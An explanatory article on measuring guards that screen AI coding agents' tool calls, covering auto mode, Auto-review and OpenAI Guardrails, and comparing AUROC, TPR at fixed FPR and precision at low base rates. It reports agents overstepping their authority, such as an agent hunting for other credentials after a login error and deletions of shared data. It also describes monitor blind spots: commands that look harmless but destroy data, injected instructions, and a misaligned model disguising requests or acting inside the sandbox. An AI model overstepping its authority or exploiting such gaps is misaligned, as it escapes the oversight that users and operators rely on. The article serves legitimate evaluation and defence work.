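# Measuring guards on AI agent actions when harmful actions are rare

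## What an action guard decides and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can run shell commands, edit files, fetch web pages and send messages, and each request to use a tool is a tool call. Nearly all tool calls are harmless, but occasionally one deletes data that somebody needed or sends a password outside the company. An action guard is a separate check that evaluates a proposed tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person.

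Coding agents long left this job to users, who had to approve commands one at a time and stopped reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and a setting lets them turn the prompts off. An automated guard can check the commands instead, but its accuracy is hard to measure because harmful actions are rare. A test may contain only a few dozen of them, while even a small error rate on the harmless actions can produce regular false alarms.

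### One tool call, from proposal to verdict

In one of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel line of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

Suppose the agent proposes this delete command under auto mode, the guard for Claude Code that Anthropic described in March 2026. Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*, sets out a fixed order of checks. The user's rules come first. A rule can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt, and a match usually decides the outcome. Next, read-only actions go through without review, as do edits to files in the working directory, apart from some protected locations. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second language model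 that reviews actions, including the delete command if no rule covers it.

The classifier receives only the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Auto mode removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and it removes the results of earlier tool calls because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. The classifier has to judge from this input whether the user authorized a deletion on the server, and then block or allow it. Anthropic's answer in this case is to block, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

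Other guards attach a number to the verdict. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, an experimental guard that returns "allow" or "block" with a confidence; in one recorded case it blocked a script with a confidence of 0.98. Such a number can serve as a score, but someone then has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the guard raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones. Each threshold gives one operating point, a pair of error rates. A yes-or-no guard also has an operating point, but the wording of its instructions determines it. For example, auto mode's classifier runs in two stages, and a change in the final instruction is enough to give them quite different error rates.

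If the verdict is "allow", the command runs. After a block, auto mode returns a reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to continue the task. Auto mode prompts a person when the user has written a rule requiring it, or when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in the session. Blocks and prompts both count as alarms below, but a needless block makes the agent try again, while a needless prompt takes up a person's attention.

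### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a hypothetical guard reviews 10,000 proposed actions, 10 of them harmful, and flags 8 of the harmful actions and 100 of the harmless ones. A confusion matrix is a table that shows how many harmful and harmless actions the guard flagged and how many it didn't.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 true positives | 100 false positives | 108 |
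| Allowed | 2 false negatives | 9,890 true negatives | 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful actions that the guard flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful actions that the guard does not flag, which is one minus the TPR, or 20%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless actions that the guard flags, 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, 8 out of 108, or about 7.4%. The base rate, written π, is the share of all judged actions that are harmful, 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%.

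TPR and FPR are each calculated from one column of the table, so neither changes just because harmful actions become rarer. Precision does change, because it is calculated from a row, which includes both columns. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is close to useless at this base rate, because the invented guard gets 98.98% of its verdicts right and a guard that never flagged anything would get 99.9%.

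### Who decides what counts as harmful

The table assumes that someone has already sorted the actions into harmful and harmless. Here, an action is harmful if the guard's stated policy says it should not run, which often depends on what the user authorized. Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode describes some rules that block an action regardless of what the user wants; the built-in one covers data exfiltration, the sending of private data to outsiders. Other rules block destructive actions unless an exception applies or the user has asked for exactly that action. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. If the guard allows the same force-push command after each request, it makes an error only in the first case.

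In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push.

The wording of the policy also strongly affects a guard's error rate. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested the same models on synthetic tool calls with and without written examples and counterexamples of what each rule covers. With the examples, one model's recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and its needless interruptions fell from 77 to 12 of 252 clean actions (30.6% to 4.8%). Beno is affiliated with Agent Approve, a vendor in this field, and the test did not use real sessions. But the model was the same in both conditions, so an error rate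 applies to a guard with a particular policy text and settings. For example, auto mode blocks pushes to a company's other repositories until someone lists them as trusted. The user will call that a false block, even though the classifier followed its instructions.

### Two guards in use

In April 2026, OpenAI released a close counterpart to auto mode, called Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access by default. Auto-review runs only when the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox that would otherwise need a person's approval. A separate Codex agent then approves or denies the request.

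The two guards read different inputs. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer gets a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The outputs let it check where the agent found, say, the number of a job it is trying to cancel. Auto mode's classifier doesn't see tool outputs, so it can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. But tool outputs can also expose the reviewer to hostile text, which is the reason Anthropic gives for leaving them out.

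Anthropic reported that auto mode had an FPR of 0.4% on real traffic from its own employees and an FNR of 17% (a TPR of 83%) on real overeager actions, in which the agent went further than the user had authorized. For Auto-review, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer approved 99.1% of escalated actions, those for which the agent asked to leave the sandbox, in real internal traffic and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

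The overeager actions were real in one test and synthetic in the other, so the results don't show that Auto-review catches more. They also don't show that its FPR is 0.9%. Trębacz and colleagues measured its approval rate on requests that users had approved, and people who approve nearly everything will have approved some things they shouldn't have. The 0.9% of these requests that Auto-review denied may therefore include correct denials as well as false blocks.

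A guard's denial rate also depends on which actions are in the denominator. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer denied 7. After 4 of those denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. The guard's denial rate for the same day's work is therefore about 1% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all actions.

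All of these rates come from the companies that built the guards and describe the spring 2026 versions. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then, but the current documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since.

A guard can't catch an action that never reaches it, and a published TPR may or may not count such actions as misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the target or the risk of an action unclear. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. The FNR was 70.3% on the actions the classifier judged and 81.0% over all of them. Both figures are far above Anthropic's 17%, but Ji and colleagues attribute this to a different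 workload and don't present it as a contradiction. Unlike ordinary work, their tasks concentrate on the questions of scope and consent that are hardest for auto mode.

Even when an action reaches the guard, its effects may not be apparent. Wu and colleagues give the example of the command "make clean", which runs whatever a file in the project specifies. In one workspace it removes temporary build files, and in another it deletes the source code. A guard that reads only the command gets identical input in both cases. Caper avoids this problem by first running each command in a sandbox, with a snapshot to return to, and judging what the command did. On 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command invoked a destructive tool, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode and 6.9% with Caper in its place. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, so the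 62.7% does not measure the product as sold. But the blind spot comes from what the guard reads, so a better model reading the same text would still have it. Auto-review has a different blind spot, since most of the harms in these tests happen inside the sandbox and the reviewer would never have received them.

### Where harmful actions come from

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might propose a harmful action.

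An overeager agent understands the goal but oversteps its authority in pursuing it. One agent in Anthropic's log hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use.

An honest mistake is an error about the facts, as when an agent mistakes a shared resource for a private test copy. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a July case in which GPT-5.6 tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home folder, but deleted the home folder instead. Sottiaux added that this happened most often with the sandbox and Auto-review both off. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether Auto-review would have caught the error.

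Injected instructions are text that an outsider plants in a file or web page to make the agent serve the outsider's purposes. The last reason is that the model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see this in practice. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review for this case, because a model that hides its intentions could write a request that looks innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

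All four place the fault with the agent or an attacker. In one of the test sets that Wu and colleagues use, the user can also be at fault. In 233 of its 682 tasks, the user explicitly requests something that the project's state shows to be dangerous. Whether a guard should stop such an action again depends on the policy, since under auto mode an explicit request overrides many blocks.

The source of a harmful action matters for measurement because a guard's TPR varies by source. Uploading passwords to an unknown address conflicts with nearly anything a user might have asked for, so a guard can recognize it without reading the planted text. An overeager deletion is close to what the user wanted, so the guard has to judge how far the permission went. Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases and 90.3% of synthetic overeager ones. The 99.3% covers only remote code execution, theft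 of secrets and uploads to outside services; including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues reply that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to deny, so the disagreement is as much about how the cases were labeled as about the guard.

An overall TPR is thus a weighted average, with weights set by whoever assembles the test. Auto-review's TPR is 90.3% on overeager cases and 99.3% on injections, so its overall TPR would be 91.2% on a test with nine overeager cases for every injection and 98.4% with the proportions reversed.

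Evaluations of action guards rely mainly on four measures. AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, measures how often a random harmful action gets a higher score than a random harmless one. TPR at a fixed FPR is the share of harmful actions the guard catches when it may flag only a small, fixed share of harmless ones, such as 1%. Attack success under defense measures how often an attacker gets the agent to carry out the attack while the guard is running. Utility under attack measures how often the agent completes the user's task during an attack without carrying out the attacker's.

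## AUROC compared with the catch rate at a low false-positive rate

When a guard gives each action a score, its TPR and FPR depend on the threshold. AUROC takes every threshold into account, while TPR at a fixed FPR uses only one, so the two measures can rank two guards in opposite orders.

### Drawing an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. To produce the curve, the guard first scores a set of labeled actions. When the threshold is above the highest score, the guard flags nothing, so the curve begins at zero on both axes. Lowering the threshold past one action at a time moves the curve up one step for each harmful action and right one step for each harmless action. Once the threshold is below every score, the guard flags everything and both rates are 100%.

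Suppose a guard scores nine actions, four harmful and five harmless:

| Threshold at | Action with this score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | harmful | 25% | 0% |
| 0.91 | harmful | 50% | 0% |
| 0.84 | harmless | 50% | 20% |
| 0.70 | harmful | 75% | 20% |
| 0.52 | harmless | 75% | 40% |
| 0.33 | harmless | 75% | 60% |
| 0.21 | harmful | 100% | 60% |
| 0.12 | harmless | 100% | 80% |
| 0.05 | harmless | 100% | 100% |

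Each step to the right adds a column to the area under the curve. The column is a fifth of the plot wide, and its height is the share of harmful actions that score above the harmless action at that step. The five heights are 50%, 75%, 75%, 100% and 100%, so the area is their average, 0.80. AUROC is therefore the chance that a random harmful action outscores a random harmless one. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because the guard scores the harmful action higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs. A tied pair counts as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

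*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives another interpretation of AUROC that is more revealing for guards. AUROC is the average TPR if every FPR from 0 to 100% is equally likely. So 99% of the weight falls on FPRs above 1%, and half falls on FPRs above 50%, where the guard would stop more than half of harmless commands.

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, because each pair it compares has one harmful action and one harmless action, however many of each the test contains. If the test contained a thousand copies of each harmless action, each step to the right on the ROC curve would become a thousand smaller steps, and the curve wouldn't change. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated this with 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. The ROC curves didn't change, but at a point where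 one classifier caught 500 positives, its false positives rose from 160 to 1,600.

AUROC does depend on which harmless actions are in the test, though. Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared programs that search genomes for microRNA genes. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.992 when the negatives were shuffled copies of real microRNAs, but 0.772 when the negatives were stretches of a worm's genome that resembled functional RNA. The program that had done worst on the shuffled copies had the highest AUROC on the worm genome.

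Action guards have the same problem, since most of what an agent does is trivially harmless. Suppose a guard's AUROC is 0.90 when all the harmless actions in the test set look risky, such as deletions the user asked for. Adding nine file reads for each of these harmless actions raises the AUROC to 0.99 if every file read scores below every harmful action. The file reads also divide the FPR by ten at any threshold that doesn't flag them, which inflates the TPR at a fixed FPR too.

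### Setting the false-positive rate first

TPR at a fixed FPR starts with a limit on false alarms. If the limit is 1% and the test contains 1,000 harmless actions, the guard may flag ten of them, so the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest harmless score. The TPR is the fraction of harmful actions that score at or above that threshold.

With the nine actions in the table, a 20% FPR limit allows one false alarm, so the threshold goes just above 0.52 and the guard catches three of the four harmful actions. A 10% limit allows no false alarms, so the threshold goes just above 0.84 and the guard catches two. On the plot, the catch rate is the height of the curve at the chosen FPR. Only the harmless actions determine the threshold, so a team can set it from ordinary traffic before it has collected any attacks.

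Two hypothetical guards show how much the catch rate at a low false-positive rate (FPR) can differ from AUROC. Guard A ranks 2% of harmless actions above every harmful one and the other 98% below every harmful one. A random harmful action therefore ranks above a random harmless one 98% of the time, so Guard A's AUROC is 0.98. But at 1% FPR, the threshold is above every harmful action, and the guard catches none of them.

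Guard B ranks 80% of harmful actions above every harmless action and places the other 20% at random among the harmless ones. The first group ranks higher in every comparison with a harmless action and the second group in half of them, so the guard's AUROC is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. At 1% FPR, it catches all of the first group and about 1% of the second.

| | AUROC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR |
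|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Guard B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, Guard A raises about 200 false alarms before it reaches the first harmful action. Guard B catches 8 of the 10 with no false alarms. Anyone who has to read the alarms will prefer Guard B, despite its lower AUROC.

The table also shows a weakness of the fixed-FPR measure. Raising the limit from 1% to 2% takes Guard A from catching nothing to catching everything, so a report that gives the TPR at a single FPR can miss a large change just above it. It can also miss a better threshold below the limit. Guard B catches 80% of harmful actions with no false alarms, and lowering its threshold until the FPR reached 1% would add about 100 false alarms and almost no extra catches.

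How high does AUROC have to be before it guarantees anything at a low FPR? The curve never falls as it moves right, so to the left of a limit α it is no higher than the TPR at α. To the right of α it is no higher than 1. AUROC is therefore at most α × TPR + (1 − α), and rearranging gives

TPR at α ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / α.

When the false-positive rate is limited to 1%, a guard with an AUROC of 0.99 could still have a true-positive rate (TPR) of zero. An AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of at least 50%, and 0.999 guarantees at least 90%. At a limit of 0.1%, the TPR could be zero even with an AUROC of 0.999.

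Less contrived score distributions also produce a gap. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.8, one of which put more positives near the top of the ranking. Their score distributions imply that, at 1% FPR, this classifier has a TPR of about 32% and the other about 4%.

### OpenAI's results for misaligned tool calls

Guardrails is OpenAI's library of ready-made checks for applications built on language models. One check compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the call is misaligned, meaning unrelated to the request or harmful. It also examines the data that tools return. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents the check and includes a table of results, which is undated but was online in November 2025. The check is a real counterpart to Guard A when it uses the small model gpt-4.1-nano, with an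 AUROC of 0.943 but a recall of 0.000 at 1% FPR. With gpt-4.1-mini, the default, it had an AUROC of 0.993 and a recall of 0.986 at the same FPR.

The test consisted of 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them misaligned. In one example, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague, and the agent also requests a list of the user's bank accounts. This is much easier to spot than an agent deleting slightly more than it was told to, which may be why the larger models scored almost perfectly.

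The same table gives precision at several levels of recall, so we can estimate gpt-4.1-nano's FPR at each level. At 80% recall its precision was 98.2%, which means about 400 correct alarms and 7 or 8 false ones. The test had 500 harmless conversations, so the FPR was about 1.5%. The check therefore caught nothing at a 1% FPR but about 80% of harmful conversations at 1.5%. At 90% recall, the FPR rose to about one in six.

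The default model's results fit Guard B's pattern. If 98.6% of the misaligned conversations score above every harmless one, and the other 1.4% tie with the harmless ones, the AUROC is 0.986 + 0.007 = 0.993, as reported. The two models differ by only 0.05 in AUROC, but the default model catches nearly all the misaligned conversations within the limit, while the other catches none.

### Tied scores

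A jump from zero to 80% probably means that gpt-4.1-nano gave hundreds of conversations the same top score. Any threshold flags either all the actions that share a score or none of them, so some FPRs can't be achieved.

A guard might give its highest score to 700 of 1,000 harmful actions and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones. A threshold above that score flags nothing, and a threshold at or below it gives an FPR of at least 3%, so no threshold gives 1%. The TPR "at 1% FPR" then depends on how the software draws the curve between the two reachable points. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe three conventions. If the software counts the tied harmless actions first, the TPR is 0. If it counts the harmful ones first, the TPR is 70%. If it draws a straight line between the points, the TPR is about 23%, which a team could achieve in practice only by ignoring two-thirds of the tied alarms at random. Reporting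 the nearest FPR the guard can reach, and the TPR there, is more informative.

OpenAI has since moved its Guardrails documentation to new sites, where a newer version of *Prompt Injection Detection* reports results on different data. This version is also undated but was online by March 2026. Most of the new test comes from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents with tools encounter planted instructions. OpenAI added 537 synthetic conversations, all misaligned, for a total of 1,486 misaligned examples and only 97 harmless ones.

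| Model | AUROC, 2025 table | TPR at 1% FPR, 2025 table | AUROC, 2026 table | TPR at 1% FPR, 2026 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.9931 | 0.5845 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.9536 | 0.0000 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.9990 | 0.998 | 0.9794 | 0.0000 |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9930 | 0.986 | 0.9865 | 0.0000 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 0.000 | not listed | not listed |

The default model now has a TPR of zero, mostly because the test has only 97 harmless examples. One false alarm among them is an FPR of 1.03%, so a 1% limit allows none, and a single harmless example that shares the top score reduces the TPR to zero. The model's precision is 0.9986 at 80%, 90% and 95% recall, which implies about two false alarms. It therefore caught at least 95% of the misaligned examples at an FPR of about 2%. The identical precision at all three levels is also consistent with a large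 group of tied scores.

The 97 harmless examples are too few to measure how well the default check works at 1% FPR, so its AUROC of 0.9865 is not evidence that it works at that rate. The results also don't show that the check catches nothing in use. Neither table gives the error rates at 0.7, the threshold in OpenAI's sample configuration, which a team copying that configuration would use. Such a team can test the check on its own labeled data with OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, which reports AUROC and precision at set levels of recall.

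### Guards that answer only yes or no

A guard that returns only "allow" or "block" is the extreme case of tied scores. It has only two scores, so its ROC curve is a single operating point. Claude Code's auto mode is one such guard. By Anthropic's figures, it has an FPR of 0.4% and a TPR of 83%, although the two rates come from different sets of actions.

Without a score, a team has no good way to move the dot. Suppose it wanted auto mode's FPR to be 0.1%. It could ignore three out of four alarms at random, but that would also discard three-quarters of the catches and leave a TPR of about 21%. The only alternative is to change the guard, for example by rewriting its instructions, and measure it again.

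Software will still compute an area for such a guard by drawing straight lines from the dot to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot. This area is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, or about 0.91 for auto mode. It depends only on the difference between the two rates, and comparing it with the AUROC of a guard that produces real scores is misleading.

Comparisons between yes-or-no guards are often inconclusive. A guard with a higher TPR and a lower FPR than another is better on that test, but if both rates are higher, it may rank actions better or its developers may just have chosen a lower threshold. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a test published by Mozilla.ai, reduces every guard's output to valid or invalid to compare them on the same terms. On attacks hidden in emails, a guard named Deepset had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.64, so about 36% of its flags were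 false alarms. Nobody can tell from the verdicts alone whether a higher threshold would have removed most of those false alarms while still catching nearly all the attacks.

Some comparisons combine the two rates. Artificial Analysis's comparison of guard models for unsafe content, made in partnership with NVIDIA, leads with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 measures performance at one threshold, and because it includes precision, it also depends on how many unsafe examples are in the test.

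A developer can sometimes get a score from a yes-or-no guard by asking the underlying model how confident it is, as Caper does, or by running the guard several times and counting the votes to block. But five runs give only six possible scores, so ties remain a problem.

### Areas that emphasize the low end

Partial AUROC is the area under only the part of the curve to the left of a chosen FPR, so it uses more than a single point but less than the whole curve. Dividing this area by the chosen FPR gives the average TPR over all FPRs up to that limit. For a limit of 1%, the average is 0 for Guard A and about 0.80 for Guard B. For a limit of 5%, it is 0.60 for Guard A and about 0.81 for Guard B. Guard A's average rises this much because it catches every harmful action once its FPR passes 2%.

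Partial AUROC is less sensitive than a single point to a jump just beside the limit, but someone still has to choose the cutoff. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe a variant, the concentrated ROC curve, that stretches the left side of the plot instead of cutting off the right. With one common setting, FPRs below 50% take up 97% of the plot's width. Someone also has to choose how much to stretch the plot, and like the ordinary ROC curve, the concentrated curve does not change with the base rate.

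A precision-recall curve, unlike an ROC curve, changes with the base rate. It uses the same thresholds but plots precision against recall. In the example with nine actions, precision is 100% at a threshold of 0.91, 67% at 0.84 and 75% at 0.70, so it can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. A guard that scores at random has a precision equal to the base rate at every threshold, which is 0.5 if half of the test actions are harmful and 0.001 if one in a thousand is.

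The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) therefore means little unless we know what share of the test actions are harmful. When half are harmful, Guard A's AUPRC is about 0.92 and Guard B's is about 0.94. When one in a thousand is harmful, Guard A's falls to about 0.02, while Guard B's is still 0.80. Each guard ranks actions the same way in both tests, but in the second, harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones at the top of Guard A's ranking, which lowers its precision.

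### Whether precision-recall curves suit rare events better

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots can be misleadingly reassuring when negatives are common, because readers see a small FPR and don't work out how many false positives it produces. In a test on the worm genome, 111 of 13,555 candidates were real microRNAs. The ROC curves looked respectable, but most of the programs were barely more precise than random guessing. The best program by AUROC was also not the best by area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 but an AUPRC of 0.106, because it did better among the highest-scoring candidates.

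In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the general claim that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. They prove that each measure equals one minus an average over the positive cases, which for a guard are the harmful actions. For AUROC, this is the average share of all harmless actions that rank above each harmful one. For AUPRC, it is the average share of harmless actions among everything that ranks above each harmful one. If a developer swaps a harmful action with the harmless one just above it, AUROC improves by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, while AUPRC improves more if the pair is near the top.

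McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which errors matter, which rarity alone doesn't determine. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising drug candidates. They recommend AUROC when misses are the main concern, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will be low and errors among the top scores won't affect which patients the test misses.

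They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC is better than AUROC when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Their other objection is that AUPRC favors groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, selecting models by AUPRC improved the ranking much more in the 5% group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, it made the ranking in the 1% group worse. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups together. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar rates, and the effect was larger where the rates differed more. If harmful actions were five times as common in web browsing as in database work, selecting versions of a guard by AUPRC could likewise produce one that improves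 mainly on browsing.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier only analyze how to evaluate a finished model, where the reader wants to know how many alarms will be correct. McDermott and colleagues focus mainly on choosing between models, and they accept that a high AUROC can mislead readers. They also don't object to reporting both areas or the full curves.

Action guards share features with both of McDermott and colleagues' cases. A missed deletion can do far more harm than a false block, as in cancer screening. But agents propose so many harmless actions that a low threshold would be unworkable, so the errors that matter are near the top of the ranking. This favors AUPRC over AUROC if the test has a realistic mix of harmful and harmless actions, which few tests do. TPR at the FPR the team can tolerate is a more direct measure and doesn't depend on the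 mix.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

Hand's criticism is more fundamental than the familiar complaint that AUROC gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. Suppose each missed harmful action causes a fixed loss, each false alarm causes another, and correct verdicts cause none. For any ratio between the two losses, some threshold minimizes the total loss. A developer who doesn't know the ratio can average these minimum losses over all plausible ratios, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

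Hand shows that AUROC is equivalent to an average of this kind, but with weights that come from the classifier's own scores, so two guards with different score distributions get different weights. AUROC might rate one guard mostly as if a missed deletion were as bad as 20 false blocks, and another mostly as if it were as bad as 500, even though deleting a database does the same harm whichever guard misses it. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

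His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. Anagnostopoulos and Hand's software for computing it provides default weights for users who have no information about how serious a missed positive is compared with a false alarm. Users who have some information can enter their own weights.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that AUROC can be given a consistent meaning. Hand assumes that the user always picks the threshold that minimizes loss, given how serious each kind of error is. A user might instead decide what share of cases to flag and set the threshold to match. In a talk announced by UCL ELLIS (2014), a machine-learning group at University College London, Flach described AUROC as the expected loss under such a "rate-driven" choice, and called the result a rehabilitation.

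The reply answers the charge of incoherence, but AUROC still isn't a good description of how people use action guards. Hand's paper shows that if every share of flagged cases from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average TPR is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC. When harmful actions are rare, π is small and this average is almost the same as AUROC. It would be the right average for a team that was as likely to flag 70% of its agent's tool calls as 0.7%, but no team is. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) advise choosing the measure according to how the user will set the threshold and what the user knows about the conditions of use. For a team with a firm limit on false alarms, this suggests using the TPR at that limit.

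### When AUROC is the better choice

AUROC is most useful before the developer has chosen a threshold. A developer comparing two versions of a guard may not have decided whether an alarm will block the action or prompt a person, and the tolerable FPR depends on that decision. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC here because it weights every correction to the ranking equally. AUROC also uses every harmless action in the test. With a 1% FPR limit and 1,000 harmless actions, the threshold depends on about ten of them, so the TPR at that limit can vary considerably from one sample to the next.

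If one guard's ROC curve is above the other's everywhere, that guard has the higher AUROC and also the higher TPR at any FPR the developer eventually chooses. If the curves cross, the guard with the higher AUROC can have the lower TPR at the chosen FPR. Hand expects crossings to be common, because developers usually compare similar versions of the same classifier. He cites a study in which a single classifier was best at every threshold on only one of ten datasets.

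The curves of Guard A and Guard B cross at an FPR of 2%, and Guard A, which has the higher AUROC, is the better choice for some uses. Suppose a guard that uses little compute screens every action and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first guard can run at an FPR of 2%, since its false alarms only add some computation. At that setting, Guard A passes on every harmful action and only 2% of the harmless ones, while Guard B misses about a fifth of the harmful actions, so the second guard never checks them.

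## How the base rate turns a small error rate into mostly false alarms

Most of a guard's alarms can be false even when its FPR is low, because its precision also depends on the base rate, π.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a guard judges N actions. Of these, πN are harmful, and the guard flags πN × TPR of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and the guard flags (1 − π)N × FPR of them by mistake. Precision is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels:

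precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. For a guard with the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode, a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 0.4%, it gives the following results per 100,000 judged actions:

| Base rate | Harmful actions | Caught | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% | 5 |
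| 0.01% | 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% | 48 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the actions in every row are harmless. Precision falls because the guard has fewer and fewer harmful actions to catch.

The base rates in the table are hypothetical, and the FPR is uncertain. Anthropic measured it on 10,000 real tool calls, so 0.4% is about 40 blocked calls. Anthropic doesn't say whether it first removed harmful calls from the sample. If some of the 40 blocks were correct, the true FPR is lower and the precision is higher.

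Dividing real alarms by false ones, instead of by all alarms, gives a simpler formula:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

The left side is the odds that an alarm is real. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds that an action is harmful before the guard checks it. The second fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the guard is to flag a harmful action than a harmless one. Auto mode's likelihood ratio is 83 / 0.4, or 207.5. At a base rate of 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the odds that an alarm is real are 207.5 to 999, or about 1 to 5.

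The odds form shows why reducing false alarms usually improves precision more than catching more harmful actions does. If auto mode caught every harmful action, its likelihood ratio would rise only to 250, and its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would rise from 17% to 20%. Halving its FPR instead would double its current likelihood ratio and raise precision to 29%.

The likelihood ratios of successive checks can be multiplied, provided that each later check's rates are measured on the actions already flagged by the earlier ones. Auto mode's fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and 93.4% of overeager ones, a likelihood ratio of about 11. The second stage checks only the actions that the first has flagged. It upholds the flag on about 89% of the harmful actions that reach it and 4.7% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 19. Multiplying the two gives the ratio for the whole pipeline,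 apart from rounding. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 1% of the actions flagged by the first stage are harmful, compared with 17% of those flagged by both. A second check that repeated the first one's mistakes would have a ratio close to 1, so it would barely change the share of flagged actions that are harmful.

How low does the FPR have to be for half of all alarms to be real? The odds are then 1, so

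FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π).

For most alarms to be real at a base rate of 0.01%, a guard with a TPR of 83% must have an FPR below about 0.008%, or one false alarm in 12,000 harmless actions. Auto mode's measured FPR is 48 times that limit. At a base rate of 0.1%, the limit is 0.08%. As a rule of thumb, the FPR can't be higher than the base rate. TPR at 1% FPR is therefore measured at a threshold where most alarms are false, unless at least 1% of the judged actions are harmful.

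### The argument in intrusion detection

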